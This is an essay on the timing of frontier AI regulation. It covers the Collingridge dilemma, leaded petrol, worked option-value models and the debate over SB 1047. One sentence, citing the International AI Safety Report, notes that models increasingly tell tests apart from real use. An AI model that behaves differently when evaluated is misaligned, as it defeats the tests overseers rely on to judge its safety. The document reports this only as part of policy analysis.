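# When to Regulate Frontier AI: The Collingridge Dilemma and Option Value

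## The dilemma Collingridge described

A legislator voting on a bill to regulate frontier AI has to judge its timing as well as its content. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Suppose the bill contains a mandate, a binding requirement that limits how companies build, release or use AI, and this mandate forbids the release of any new frontier model that fails a safety test. If the bill passes this year, its drafters must choose the test before researchers agree on which dangers are serious or how to detect them. If the legislature waits five years, it will know more, but by then hospitals and banks may depend on the models, and the companies that sell them will have more money and allies to resist the bill.

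In *The social control of technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about its effects. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. Its first half, the information problem, is that nobody can predict a technology's effects well until people have developed it and used it widely. The second, the power problem, is that wide use makes people dependent on the technology and creates groups with an interest in keeping things as they are. By then, Collingridge wrote, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

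A government could manage either half of the dilemma alone. It could act early, while change was easy, if it could foresee the effects, or wait and see if it could still change course late. So there are two ways out, better foresight or control that lasts longer, and Collingridge chose the second.

With frontier AI, the information problem starts with defining what the law should cover. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that definitions are difficult even at the frontier because the technology changes quickly. Some of the technical questions a regulator would have to settle have no good answers today, and a few may never have any.

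### How technologies become entrenched

A technology or a rule becomes entrenched when investment, habits, dependence and organised interests make it hard to change. Collingridge used lead in petrol as one of his cases.

Researchers first tried lead in 1921 as an "anti-knock" additive, which stops fuel from igniting unevenly in an engine, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*. By 1925 the United States had chosen leaded petrol as its main fuel. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts a warning from Yandell Henderson, professor of physiology at Yale, who told a conference that lead was as serious a public health menace as infectious disease and that conditions would worsen only gradually. Public health advocates of the 1920s also argued that alternatives to lead existed.

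Leaded fuel then remained in use for several decades. In the 1930s the leading scientific authority on environmental lead was Robert Kehoe, whose findings came to set the threshold below which officials treated exposure as safe, and that threshold was wrong. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge's work treats this as a general hazard, the "Kehoe problem", in which a few experts come to dominate a field and their errors pass into the rules. *The rise and fall of leaded petrol*, a Chemistry World column, expresses amazement at how intensely the fuel companies fought for lead additives. Lead's position weakened as drivers and neighbours came to see car exhaust as dangerous and manufacturers turned to the catalytic converter, a filter containing platinum. Lead disabled the platinum, so cars with converters could not use leaded fuel.

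The case fits the power problem better than the information problem. A competent physiologist had given the warning before the choice was final, but nobody had proof strong enough to overcome opposition from the people who stood to profit, and Kehoe's threshold then made such proof harder to obtain. Knowledge about a technology does not automatically accumulate over time, because interested parties can hold it back and a respected expert can misdirect it.

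Energy planning became hard to change in a different way, since there was no known danger for anyone to deny. Collingridge called the pattern the hedging circle. Planners forecast demand generously because they fear a shortage more than a surplus. To meet the forecast, they build more of the large central power stations the system already has. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more energy, so the forecast comes true. The only error the planners count is failing to meet demand, and on that measure another large station always looks safer than efficiency measures or small local generators. Genus and Stirling call this a fallacy that later experience exposed. It is awkward for anyone who proposes to wait for evidence, because the system itself produced the demand that seemed to justify it.

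Collingridge named other obstacles to changing course. Competition between firms or countries narrows the options, because rivals race to improve one design and stop looking for others. Scale also slows correction, because long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure mean that a society learns of its mistake late and pays heavily to undo it. He found these features in nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise housing, big irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle.

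### Collingridge's answer

Most short summaries of Collingridge's argument cover only the dilemma. Genus and Stirling found that even writers in responsible innovation, a field that tries to build public responsibility into research early on, often cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of his argument.

The rest is mainly a theory of how to decide in ignorance. Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people cannot avoid error. He therefore did not ask for better forecasts. He asked for decisions whose errors come to light quickly and cost little to correct. He rejected what he called the justificationist view, on which a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it beforehand, because that demand puts pressure on officials to hide what they do not know. He was just as critical of methods that fold ignorance into a single set of probabilities.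 (The criticism reaches some calculations of option value, which is what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known.)

He offered several tests for a decision:

- Corrigibility: how easily can people put a specific error right once they have found it?
- Control cost: what does it cost to apply the remedy if the decision proves mistaken? Where nobody can estimate this in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, since abandoning them wastes less.
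- Insensitivity to error: is the time needed to discover and remedy a mistake short, and do the mistaken and the correct choice make "little difference to the final pay-off"?
- Flexibility: does the decision leave other options open, or does it tie everyone to one technology?

A rough calculation, not Collingridge's own, shows why his tests matter. The loss from a mistake is roughly the harm it does each year, times the years it takes to find and undo, plus the control cost. A mistake that does 10 units of harm a year, lasts eight years and has a control cost of 40 causes a loss of 120. If people find and undo the same mistake in two years, with a control cost of 5, the loss is 25. A decision-maker in the second case could be wrong four times as often and still lose less. Collingridge's tests aim to reduce the loss from each mistake, whereas forecasting lowers the chance of making one.

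Collingridge acknowledged that flexibility has drawbacks. Many small power plants are easier to correct than a few huge ones, but they lose economies of scale. The approach also requires constant monitoring of old technologies as well as new ones, and a willingness to reverse deep commitments when monitoring reveals a problem. He thought a society should avoid decisions that cannot be broken into small steps.

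Collingridge framed the tests for technologies, but they also apply fairly well to laws. A statute that permanently fixes one technical standard has a high control cost, particularly once firms have built their compliance departments around it, whereas a requirement an agency can amend within months has a low one. The same tests also count against letting a technology spread until nobody can do without it. The remedy therefore does not by itself favour acting early or late, and citing Collingridge simply as an argument for early regulation leaves out part of his argument.

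### Objections to the dilemma

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the dilemma arises from human decisions and institutions, which deliberate regulation can change, and so is not a universal constant. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, about knowledge, and about power and the actors who hold it. They argue that changes in how science and industry work together put all three in doubt.

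The history of leaded petrol partly supports the critics, because there was an early warning and there were claimed alternatives. But Collingridge would have agreed with them. Both works note that he did not think the dilemma insurmountable, and a book of remedies would make no sense if he had. The objection is strong against fatalism but weaker against the dilemma itself, because a situation that people chose can still be ruinously expensive to leave, especially when millions of them chose it separately, as energy consumers did.

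A more damaging objection is that knowledge and control do not trade off so neatly. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, accepts that the tension between them is real and widespread, but finds that industrial democracies have handled environmental and safety risks since the 1970s much better than a strict reading of the dilemma would predict. One reason is that new technologies often carry familiar risks. Regulators can know what a new engine's exhaust will do without understanding the engine, because the chemistry of the pollutants is already known. Control eventually caught up in these cases, though millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone cleaned them up.

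Nuclear power fits Collingridge's argument less well, although he regarded it as the clearest instance of the dilemma. The risk was poorly understood because severe accidents are rare and have complex causes. But it was well controlled, because the danger was confined to a small number of plants with competent operators and several layers of backup. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports zero projected radiation deaths from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. For Chernobyl, the worst accident, it reports about 35 deaths soon afterwards and some 4,000 projected deaths from cancer. By comparison, coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone.

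These figures refute the claim that societies cannot manage a technology they understand badly, but they do not fully answer Collingridge's own complaint, which was largely about inflexibility. A reactor can be safe and still be a large, slow, capital-heavy commitment that a country cannot easily abandon. The article's optimism about letting control lag and then catch up also holds only if no sudden collapse or irreversible damage occurs in the meantime. The article identifies some kinds of risk that have been harder to manage, including those with newly discovered causes, those that depend heavily on how people and politics respond, and those that come from diffuse, weakly defined technological capabilities. General-purpose AI looks very much like the last of these.

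Other criticisms concern the remedy. Johnston in 1984 and Kiran in 2012 read Collingridge as separating technology too sharply from society. Collingridge answered this charge in 1985, saying that the story of a technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. Genus and Stirling are sympathetic to Collingridge but make two points that seem to me harder to answer.

Collingridge never explained who counts as affected by a technology or how such people would gain real influence over it. A policy of small steps is also hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change that call for urgent, large-scale action. Some scholars suggest that small steps can add up to something radical, but they concede that the tension remains. The same tension arises for AI if capabilities advance in larger steps than policy does.

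In *A forensics of wishing*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to treating the dilemma as a puzzle to solve, arguing that anyone who does so already thinks of the future as something to engineer. His objection applies more to ambitious forecasting than to Collingridge, who assumed that such engineering would go wrong.

### The evidence dilemma and the pacing problem

The governments that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a regular scientific review of advanced AI. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), restates the problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious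 damage.

The evidence dilemma is close to Collingridge's but not identical. In his version, legislators lack grounds for acting early and lack the power to act later. The evidence dilemma puts more weight on the consequences of acting too early, which can leave a bad rule in place, and of acting too late, which can allow harm that a rule could have prevented. It also accounts for rules becoming entrenched, as technologies do.

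Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to two causes. The first is a gap in the science. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. The second is that companies know things that governments do not, including their training data, the safety problems that came up and their models' results on internal tests. This second cause has little to do with the age of the technology. Companies already have the information, and a legislature that waits for it may not get it without requiring disclosure.

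Frontier AI also has the power problem. Applications in health care, finance and education rely on a small number of models, and Bengio and colleagues note that fixing a fault after deployment disrupts the operations that depend on the model. By the 2026 edition, at least 700 million people were using the leading systems each week. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are harder to reverse than any of Collingridge's cases. Refiners could remove lead from petrol at a cost, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. Still, some AI risks depend on things that governments already know how to regulate. A biological attack, for example, requires physical materials such as reagents, which governments can control without first understanding the model that gave the advice.

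People often confuse Collingridge's dilemma with the pacing problem, which concerns only the speed of law. Larry Downes's usual statement of the pacing problem is quoted in *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018): "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." Thierer (2018), in *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism*, treats the dilemma as little more than a restatement of the pacing problem that puts more stress on social causes and implies that technologies should be controlled early. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) distinguishes the two and describes the pacing problem as making the dilemma worse, which seems the better reading.

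Faster legislation would solve one of these problems but not the other. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Some rules, for example, decide which models to cover by the computing power used to train them. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which may leave such thresholds out of date. A legislature that could amend its statutes every month could keep the thresholds current. But it still would not know when it voted which capabilities would prove dangerous, and by the time it found out, people who had come to depend on the models would resist new restrictions.

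## How option value is calculated when rules and harms are hard to undo

Economists use option value, the worth of keeping a choice open, to compare taking a step now with taking it later when either course may close off choices. They developed this method for decisions about forests, factories and pollution.

An example with invented numbers shows how the method applies to a mandate on frontier AI. There are two periods, say two legislative terms, and costs count equally in both (there is no discounting). AI is dangerous with probability 0.2. If it is dangerous and unregulated, it does harm worth 100 in each period. A mandate prevents all of that harm but costs 30 per period in compliance and lost benefits, whether or not AI is dangerous. Nobody knows whether it is dangerous until the end of the first period, when everybody finds out.

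| Policy | Cost if AI is dangerous | Cost if AI is safe | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent mandate | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| No rule, ever | 200 | 0 | 40 |
| Mandate now, with repeal if AI proves safe | 60 | 30 | 36 |
| Wait, then a mandate only if AI proves dangerous | 130 | 0 | 26 |

The last column gives the expected cost, weighting the dangerous case by 0.2 and the safe case by 0.8. For example, if a government waits and AI is dangerous, the harm costs 100 and the mandate that follows costs 30. If AI is safe, waiting costs nothing. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.2 × 130 = 26.

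Waiting is the cheapest policy here, but it is no more flexible than the repealable mandate. Under either policy, the government pays for a second-period mandate only if AI is dangerous, at an expected cost of 6. The two differ only in the first period, when a mandate costs 30 and leaving AI unregulated causes an expected harm of 20. If the harm were 200 a period instead of 100, the mandate would be the better first step, with a total expected cost of 36 against 46 for waiting and the same prospect of learning. As long as both steps are easy to undo, a government can choose between them on first-period costs alone.

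### Option value, quasi-option value and real options

The calculation goes back to two 1974 articles. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, started from the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated probabilities as certainties. They asked whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows what it is worth undeveloped. Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not particularly risk-averse.

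The proof is short in the version that Anthony Fisher, Arrow's co-author, later gave. In Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, a planner decides in each of two periods whether to preserve a tract or develop it, and development is permanent. Call the second-period benefit of preserving P and that of developing D. A planner who has left the land alone and learns the truth before the second decision can expect E[max(P, D)], the average of whichever turns out better. A planner who must settle the second decision on today's beliefs gets max(E[P], E[D]), the better of the two averages. The value of keeping the choice open is the difference:

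E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

It cannot be negative, because a planner who sees the answer first can always make the choice they would have made blind.

In the AI example, a permanent mandate replaces development as the irreversible choice. If a government leaves AI unregulated in period one and decides on period two using only its present beliefs, it will leave AI unregulated again, because the expected loss in period two is 20 without the mandate and 30 with it. Its expected loss over both periods is then 40. If it can learn more before deciding on period two, that total falls to 26, so keeping the choice open is worth 14.

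Arrow and Fisher called this quantity quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older "option value" that depends on people's dislike of risk and can be negative. The two names have since been used interchangeably. Economists who study investment separately reached much the same idea, which they call a real option, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly step later. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), Robert Pindyck observed that firms mostly cannot recover what they invest but can usually delay investing. In their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Pindyck considered a firm deciding whether to build a factory when next year's price for its product may rise or fall. The usual rule is to build if the expected returns exceed the cost. But a firm that builds today gives up the chance to see the price first, and they counted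 that lost chance as part of the cost of building. Fisher showed that their formula is formally equivalent to the one for wild land.

Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, apply the idea to AI by treating regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. This helps because it counts both the option to regulate later, which a government keeps by waiting, and the option to stop, which it keeps by passing a repealable mandate.

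None of this proves that waiting is right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected another economist who had confused quasi-option value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of preserving the land, which may well be negative. Arrow and Fisher had written that an irreversible step can still be worth taking, because irreversibility only lowers its benefits, which a planner then weighs against the costs. An analyst who has modelled the later decision properly has already counted quasi-option value and should not add it again. The 26 in the table includes the 14, so citing the 14 as a further reason to wait would count it twice.

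### What has to be true for waiting to have value

Fisher states that the option to postpone has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting, and that the information has value only if the decision-maker is still free to use it. If nobody in the example learned anything after period one, a government that waited would face the same odds and get 40, the same as having no rule. The result is also 40 if everyone learns the truth but the legislature cannot pass the mandate.

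Information is also worthless when it would not change the decision. Suppose the mandate cost 120 a period. A government comparing costs would not impose it even to prevent a proven harm of 100. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the opposite case with a forest. If the forest proves valuable, preserving it yields 320 and clearing it yields 140. If it proves ordinary, clearing still yields 140 but preserving yields only 60. The owner's best choice depends on which is true, so it is worth waiting to find out.

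All these calculations assume that information arrives whether or not anyone takes the irreversible step, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. They agree that the case for some development gets stronger if only development can reveal the answer, as when a company must drill to find out whether there is oil. The AI example takes it for granted that we can learn by waiting.

### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

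The land and the ring road each involve one irreversible step that everyone can agree on, but pollution policy involves two. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck 1998, published in a journal in 2000) describes both. Firms that install filters or scrap machinery to comply with a rule cannot get the money back, so a government that acts early gives up the chance to avoid a sunk cost. But pollution may stay in the air for decades and permanently ruin ecosystems, so acting early also brings what Pindyck calls a sunk benefit. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both effects, so it overstates the case for a rule by leaving out the first and understates it by leaving out the second.

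Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, since time runs only one way. For a decision about timing, irreversibility is a matter of degree that depends on how far people can later undo a step, or its harm, at acceptable cost.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) uses a small model to show how much the degree of irreversibility matters. A policy has a sunk cost of $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, but in ten years that figure will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The pollutant decays at 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. On an ordinary calculation, the policy is worth adopting at once because its benefits come to $2.5 billion.

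Pindyck then compares adopting the policy now with waiting ten years and adopting it only if the damage proves high. Waiting saves $1.330 billion, because the government would pay later and has only a 50% chance of paying at all, but it adds $1.243 billion of pollution damage. Waiting is therefore better by $87 million, even though adopting now passes the ordinary cost-benefit test.

Small changes in how reversible either the damage or the policy is can change the answer. If the pollutant decays at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage from delay rises to $1.492 billion and immediate adoption is better by $162 million. If the decay rate stays at 2% but the government can recover 90% of the policy's cost on repeal, immediate adoption is better by $98 million. If the government can recover less than 62.5% of the cost, repeal would not be worthwhile even after good news. The power to repeal then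 has no value, so a mandate with half its cost recoverable may be irreversible in practice.

Pindyck's larger model favours delay. In it, the government can act at any time, and damage per ton drifts up and down at random. With no uncertainty, the government should act once damage reaches $16 a ton. If damage fluctuates by 20% a year, it should wait until $32, and at 40%, until about $60. But this result depends on how Pindyck sets up the choice. Adopting the policy commits society to the whole future path of emissions, whereas waiting another month adds only a month's pollution. He also assumes that the policy's entire cost is sunk, which he concedes may be extreme.

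Frontier AI does not fit that set-up very well. A smokestack emits a little each day, but a company that publishes an open-weight model releases it all at once, and nobody can take it back. Pindyck cites work by Charles Kolstad from 1992 on cases where both the harm and the rule are partly permanent. If only the pollution is permanent, a society that expects to learn faster should pollute less now. If the cost of the policy is also partly sunk, theory alone does not settle whether that society should pollute less or more.

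### Adding irreversibility to the example

Two more probabilities account for both kinds of irreversibility in the AI example. Let η be the probability that harm begun in period one continues in period two whatever the government does. Let ρ be the probability that a mandate that proves unneeded cannot be repealed.

Take waiting first. The expected harm in period one is still 20. If AI proves dangerous, then with probability 1 − η the government stops the harm for 30, and with probability η it suffers another 100 (and saves the 30, since a mandate would be useless). The total is

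20 + 0.2 × [30(1 − η) + 100η] = 26 + 14η

A government that acts now pays 30 in period one. In period two it pays 30 again if AI is dangerous, and also if AI is safe but the mandate is stuck:

30 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 30ρ = 36 + 24ρ

Acting now is therefore cheaper only if

14η > 10 + 24ρ

The 10 is the first-period gap between the cost of a mandate and the expected harm. The other two terms are the amounts that each irreversibility adds. At the extremes, the flexible policies are equivalent to the inflexible ones. Waiting with η = 1 costs 40, the same as never having a rule, and acting with ρ = 1 costs 60, the same as a permanent mandate.

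If the government is sure it can repeal the mandate, ρ is 0 and acting now is better only if η exceeds 0.71, so it is not enough for the harm to be more likely than not to be permanent. If ρ is above 1/6, waiting is better even if the harm is certain to be permanent, because the right-hand side is then greater than 14 and η cannot exceed 1. The chance of a stuck mandate has such a large effect because the probability that the mandate is unneeded is 0.8.

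Anyone who wants early action can therefore strengthen the case in this example by providing evidence that the harm would last or by proposing a mandate that is easier to repeal. Drafters have some control over how easily a mandate can be repealed.

Making repeal easier can also delay compliance, though. Pindyck notes that firms which expect a possible repeal will put off some of their investment in compliance until they know whether it will happen. For Pindyck, this is part of what makes a policy reversible, since firms can still avoid the spending they have put off. In the AI example, the delay also undermines the assumption that the mandate prevents all the harm from the first day, because the danger remains while a company postpones its safety work.

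### A rarer and worse danger

Many people who worry about frontier AI have in mind a much worse harm with a probability below one in five. Suppose the probability is 0.02 and the harm is 1,000 a period. Expected harm in period one is still 20, so that average alone does not distinguish this case from the earlier one.

The two totals do change. Waiting now costs 20.6 + 19.4η, and acting now costs 30.6 + 29.4ρ. Acting now wins if

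19.4η > 10 + 29.4ρ

| Chance that an unneeded mandate is stuck (ρ) | η needed: probability 0.2, harm 100 | η needed: probability 0.02, harm 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.71 | above 0.52 |
| 0.1 | above 0.89 | above 0.67 |
| 0.2 | waiting always wins | above 0.82 |
| 0.3 | waiting always wins | above 0.97 |
| 0.4 | waiting always wins | waiting always wins |

Irreversible harm matters more in the second case, where the danger is rare, even though the expected first-period harm is the same. When harm becomes permanent, society loses the benefit of stopping it, which equals the harm a mandate would have prevented minus the mandate's cost. This loss is 20 − 6 = 14 for the common danger and 20 − 0.6 = 19.4 for the rare one, because the government would hardly ever need to pay for a mandate against the rare danger.

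The loss from a stuck mandate also rises, from 24 to 29.4, because a mandate against a rare danger is more likely to prove unneeded. Both weights rise by 5.4, so moving from the common danger to the rare one strengthens the case for acting now only if η is larger than ρ. Otherwise it strengthens the case for waiting.

Pindyck's result looks like the opposite. When he widened the range of possible damage from $10–30 to $0–40 a ton, keeping the average the same, the advantage of waiting rose from $87 million to $506 million. He calls this a "good news principle" because the worse of the two outcomes does not affect the comparison, which depends on how much society would regret a costly policy if the damage turned out to be zero. His policy cannot be repealed, which corresponds to ρ = 1, and at that value the AI example leads to the same conclusion.

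If expected harm stays fixed, the severity of a possible catastrophe is thus not enough to justify early action. Even for an extremely rare danger, with first-period expected harm held at 20 and repeal certain, early action is justified only if η exceeds one half. The case for acting early also depends on either the harm being harder to undo than the rule or the expected harm being higher than 20.

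### Where the analogy with options breaks down

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a paper on companies adopting AI, repeats Adner and Levinthal's 2004 warning against calling every staged decision a real option. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limit on what can be lost in the meantime, and a real decision still to make when the time comes. A firm that holds an option can simply use it, but a government that postpones a mandate can be unsure of all three conditions.

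The option to act later is the most doubtful, because the legislature might not pass the mandate even once everyone knows AI is dangerous. If it would pass the mandate with probability q, and the mandate would still stop the harm, the expected loss from waiting is 26 + 14(1 − q). Failure to pass the mandate has the same effect on the calculation as lasting harm did. If the mandate is certain to be repealable, acting now has the lower expected loss when q is below about 0.29.

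In this example, legislative deadlock favours early action only where repeal is easier than enactment, as it may be when a law expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. Pindyck observes that adopting a policy, or changing one already in place, has a large, sunk political cost. A legislature that cannot pass a needed mandate may be equally unable to repeal an unneeded one. If enactment and repeal have the same chance of failure, f, waiting costs 26 + 14f and acting costs 36 + 24f, so waiting always costs less.

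The probabilities are an even weaker part of the calculation. In the rare-danger case with repeal certain, if the danger's probability is 1%, waiting is better whatever η is. At 2%, acting now is better if η exceeds 0.52. At 3%, expected harm in period one equals the cost of the mandate, so acting now is better if there is any chance that the harm will last. Nobody can distinguish a 1% chance of an unprecedented event from a 3% chance, yet the recommendation depends on the difference. This is why Collingridge's objection to representing ignorance as a single set of probabilities matters in practice.

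The OECD replies, for climate change, that waiting may reveal better probabilities as well as better facts, so the framework can still apply when nobody knows the odds at the start. That is a fair point, but it helps only those who can safely wait to learn the odds. Gibson and Tang consider another approach, break-even analysis, in which an analyst works out how likely a harm would have to be for a rule's benefits to cover its costs. In the example, that figure is 3% if nothing is irreversible. Legislators could then argue about whether the probability is above or below 3%, which is easier than estimating it. Given how large the harm might be, Gibson and Tang think policymakers should err on the side of caution while remaining willing to reopen their decisions.

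However, caution does not always point to one course of action. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a precautionary principle under which society pays a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while it learns. This is sensible for a forest, where doing nothing keeps the trees standing, but people keep building and using new AI models when the government does nothing. Freezing the status quo in AI would therefore require a mandate, and ρ measures the risk that society would never stop paying the premium.

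Evidence on how large option values are in practice is thin and mixed. The OECD reports a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered far less than getting the ordinary values right, such as the forest's worth to the rest of the world. In a small survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents wanted compensation for giving up a year of learning equal to more than three-quarters of what they would pay for the clean-up. The AI example seems closer to the Costa Rican result, since a change of one percentage point in the danger can outweigh any plausible refinement of η or ρ.

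Finally, a firm that waits bears both the gains and the losses of waiting, but when a government waits, they can fall on different people. Suppose that AI companies and their customers pay for the mandate and that everyone else suffers the harm. If the government acts now and can repeal, the companies and customers expect to pay 36 and the public expects to lose nothing. If it waits, and the harm can be stopped, the companies and customers expect to pay 6 and the public expects to lose 20. Waiting lowers the total by 10, and the companies and customers save enough to compensate the public in full and keep the difference, but nothing in the calculation requires them to do so. They also have an incentive to prolong the delay, and can spend part of the 30 they save in period one on fighting the mandate in period two. That lowers q and makes the option to regulate worth less than it seemed when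 the government decided to wait.

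## The case for waiting

People who want governments to delay AI laws often borrow the language of economics. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, starts from the complaint that law lags behind technology and argues that rushing to close the gap is usually a mistake. "There is value in waiting to see where problems arise," he writes. In his account, a regulator holds a real option, meaning it can act now or keep its authority in reserve until it knows more. Passing a bill today therefore gives up the chance to write a better one later, in addition to imposing compliance costs.

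Rinehart argues that existing law would still govern AI if legislators waited to pass new rules. He counts more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level, and also points to discrimination cases, consumer protection law and the power to recall products. For example, a bank whose model rejects loan applicants because of their race already breaks the law. This argument is strong for harms that resemble old ones but weaker for the dangers that frontier bills target, because courts and regulators with recall powers mostly act after somebody has been harmed.

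Rinehart answers that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. But companies hold much of the evidence, and he does not say which existing law would make them share it. He concedes that waiting has drawbacks for business too. Keeping the regulator's options open leaves companies uncertain, which is one reason large firms ask for federal rules.

The option argument draws on an older idea that supporters call permissionless innovation, in which people may build and release new technology without asking first, and the law deals with harms as they appear. The opposite is the precautionary principle, which Joshua Levine, in a 2025 paper for the Cato Institute, describes as prohibiting innovations until someone has demonstrated their safety. Levine worries most about the products that never appear because a rule stopped someone from trying. Supporters' favourite precedent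 is the internet. Thierer (2025), testifying to a House subcommittee, credits the flexible approach that Congress and the Clinton administration took in the mid-1990s with helping America dominate the digital revolution. One success does not show that the approach suits every technology, though. Permissionless innovation works where people can notice and repair harms, and the two sides dispute whether they can do so with frontier AI.

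### Ball's three conditions

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, made a more careful argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he called the bill premature. Most of its supporters agreed that the models of the day were not dangerous in the way they feared, and the bill would not have applied to any model then available to the public. They were worried about later models, and thought that a legislature which waited for those would be too late. Ball replied that this requires believing three things at once:

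- Models will leap from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, on the scale of $500 million in damage.
- The models that make this leap will be uncontrolled.
- Policymakers will stay indifferent while it happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

He found the leap the most believable of the three. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the size and value of the target than on the attacker's skill, so a model that becomes useful to attackers could cause a great deal of damage at once.

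Ball described four ways that loss of control could come about, and he doubted all of them. A frontier model could be open from the start, but someone able to spend billions would have to choose to release a dangerous model. A company could guard its closed model badly, but such companies can monitor how customers use a model and cut off abusers. An open developer such as Meta could catch up with a closed rival and publish the result, but he thought this unlikely of a firm with investors, employees and worldwide public scrutiny. Or a hostile government could build the model itself, and a lawsuit from California's attorney general would hardly deter it.

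Ball answered the concern about indifference by pointing to the pandemic, when the federal government took radical control of the economy and daily life within weeks. He noted that the Defense Production Act would let the federal government seize a laboratory's computers. California's legislature had also taken SB 1047 a long way without proof of danger, so he expected it to move faster if proof emerged. He argued that "if future models pose catastrophic risks, there will be time to update public policy."

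The argument rightly puts the burden on people who say that waiting leaves no time. But a chain of unlikely beliefs can still justify a mandate if the stakes are high enough. Suppose someone gives each of the three beliefs a 40% chance and treats them as independent. The chance that all three are true is 6.4%, which is above the 3% break-even probability in the earlier example of a rare danger, with harm of 1,000 and a mandate costing 30. To reject the mandate on those numbers, a person would have to give each belief less than about a 31% chance. The beliefs are also not independent, so the combined probability is probably higher than 6.4%, because a sudden leap makes it more likely both that a company's safeguards fail and that officials notice too late.

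Even without the leap, a slow rise in danger is enough if nobody responds to it. Leaded petrol did its damage gradually, in countries whose governments had been warned. A lot therefore depends on the third belief. Complete indifference looks less likely now that two leading American models have gone offline worldwide for 18 days because of the US government (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

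### What Ball has written since

Ball's position has changed since 2024. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that a frontier law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Their example of a trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Companies that spend this much change more slowly than their models do, and small firms would be exempt. Some risks also don't come from any single model. A developer might guard an algorithmic secret so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems.

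The purpose of such a law matters more to the question of timing than its trigger does. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its chief task, at least for now, may be to reduce uncertainty about the risks. In 2024 Ball wanted evidence before a law, but here he treats a law as partly a way to get it. They also warn that if a statute applied only to models with proven dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. Waiting to pass any law creates the same problem, because a company that expects proof of danger to lead to a mandate has just as much reason not to look for it.

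They take no position on how strict the duties should be, so the paper does not endorse a mandate. Later in 2025 Ball, impressed by the new "reasoning" models, supported SB 53, the successor to the bill he had opposed. He still fears entrenched rules. After five months in the Trump administration, where he led the staff drafting of its AI Action Plan, he told 80,000 Hours that his big concern was locking in "some suboptimal dynamic". In 2026 he announced on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he was joining OpenAI, a company that any frontier law would cover, to build a frontier policy team.

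### SB 1047 and its veto

People who argue that a mandate can come too soon usually cite SB 1047. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered a new model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A lower cost threshold, $10 million, applied to anyone fine-tuning such a model.

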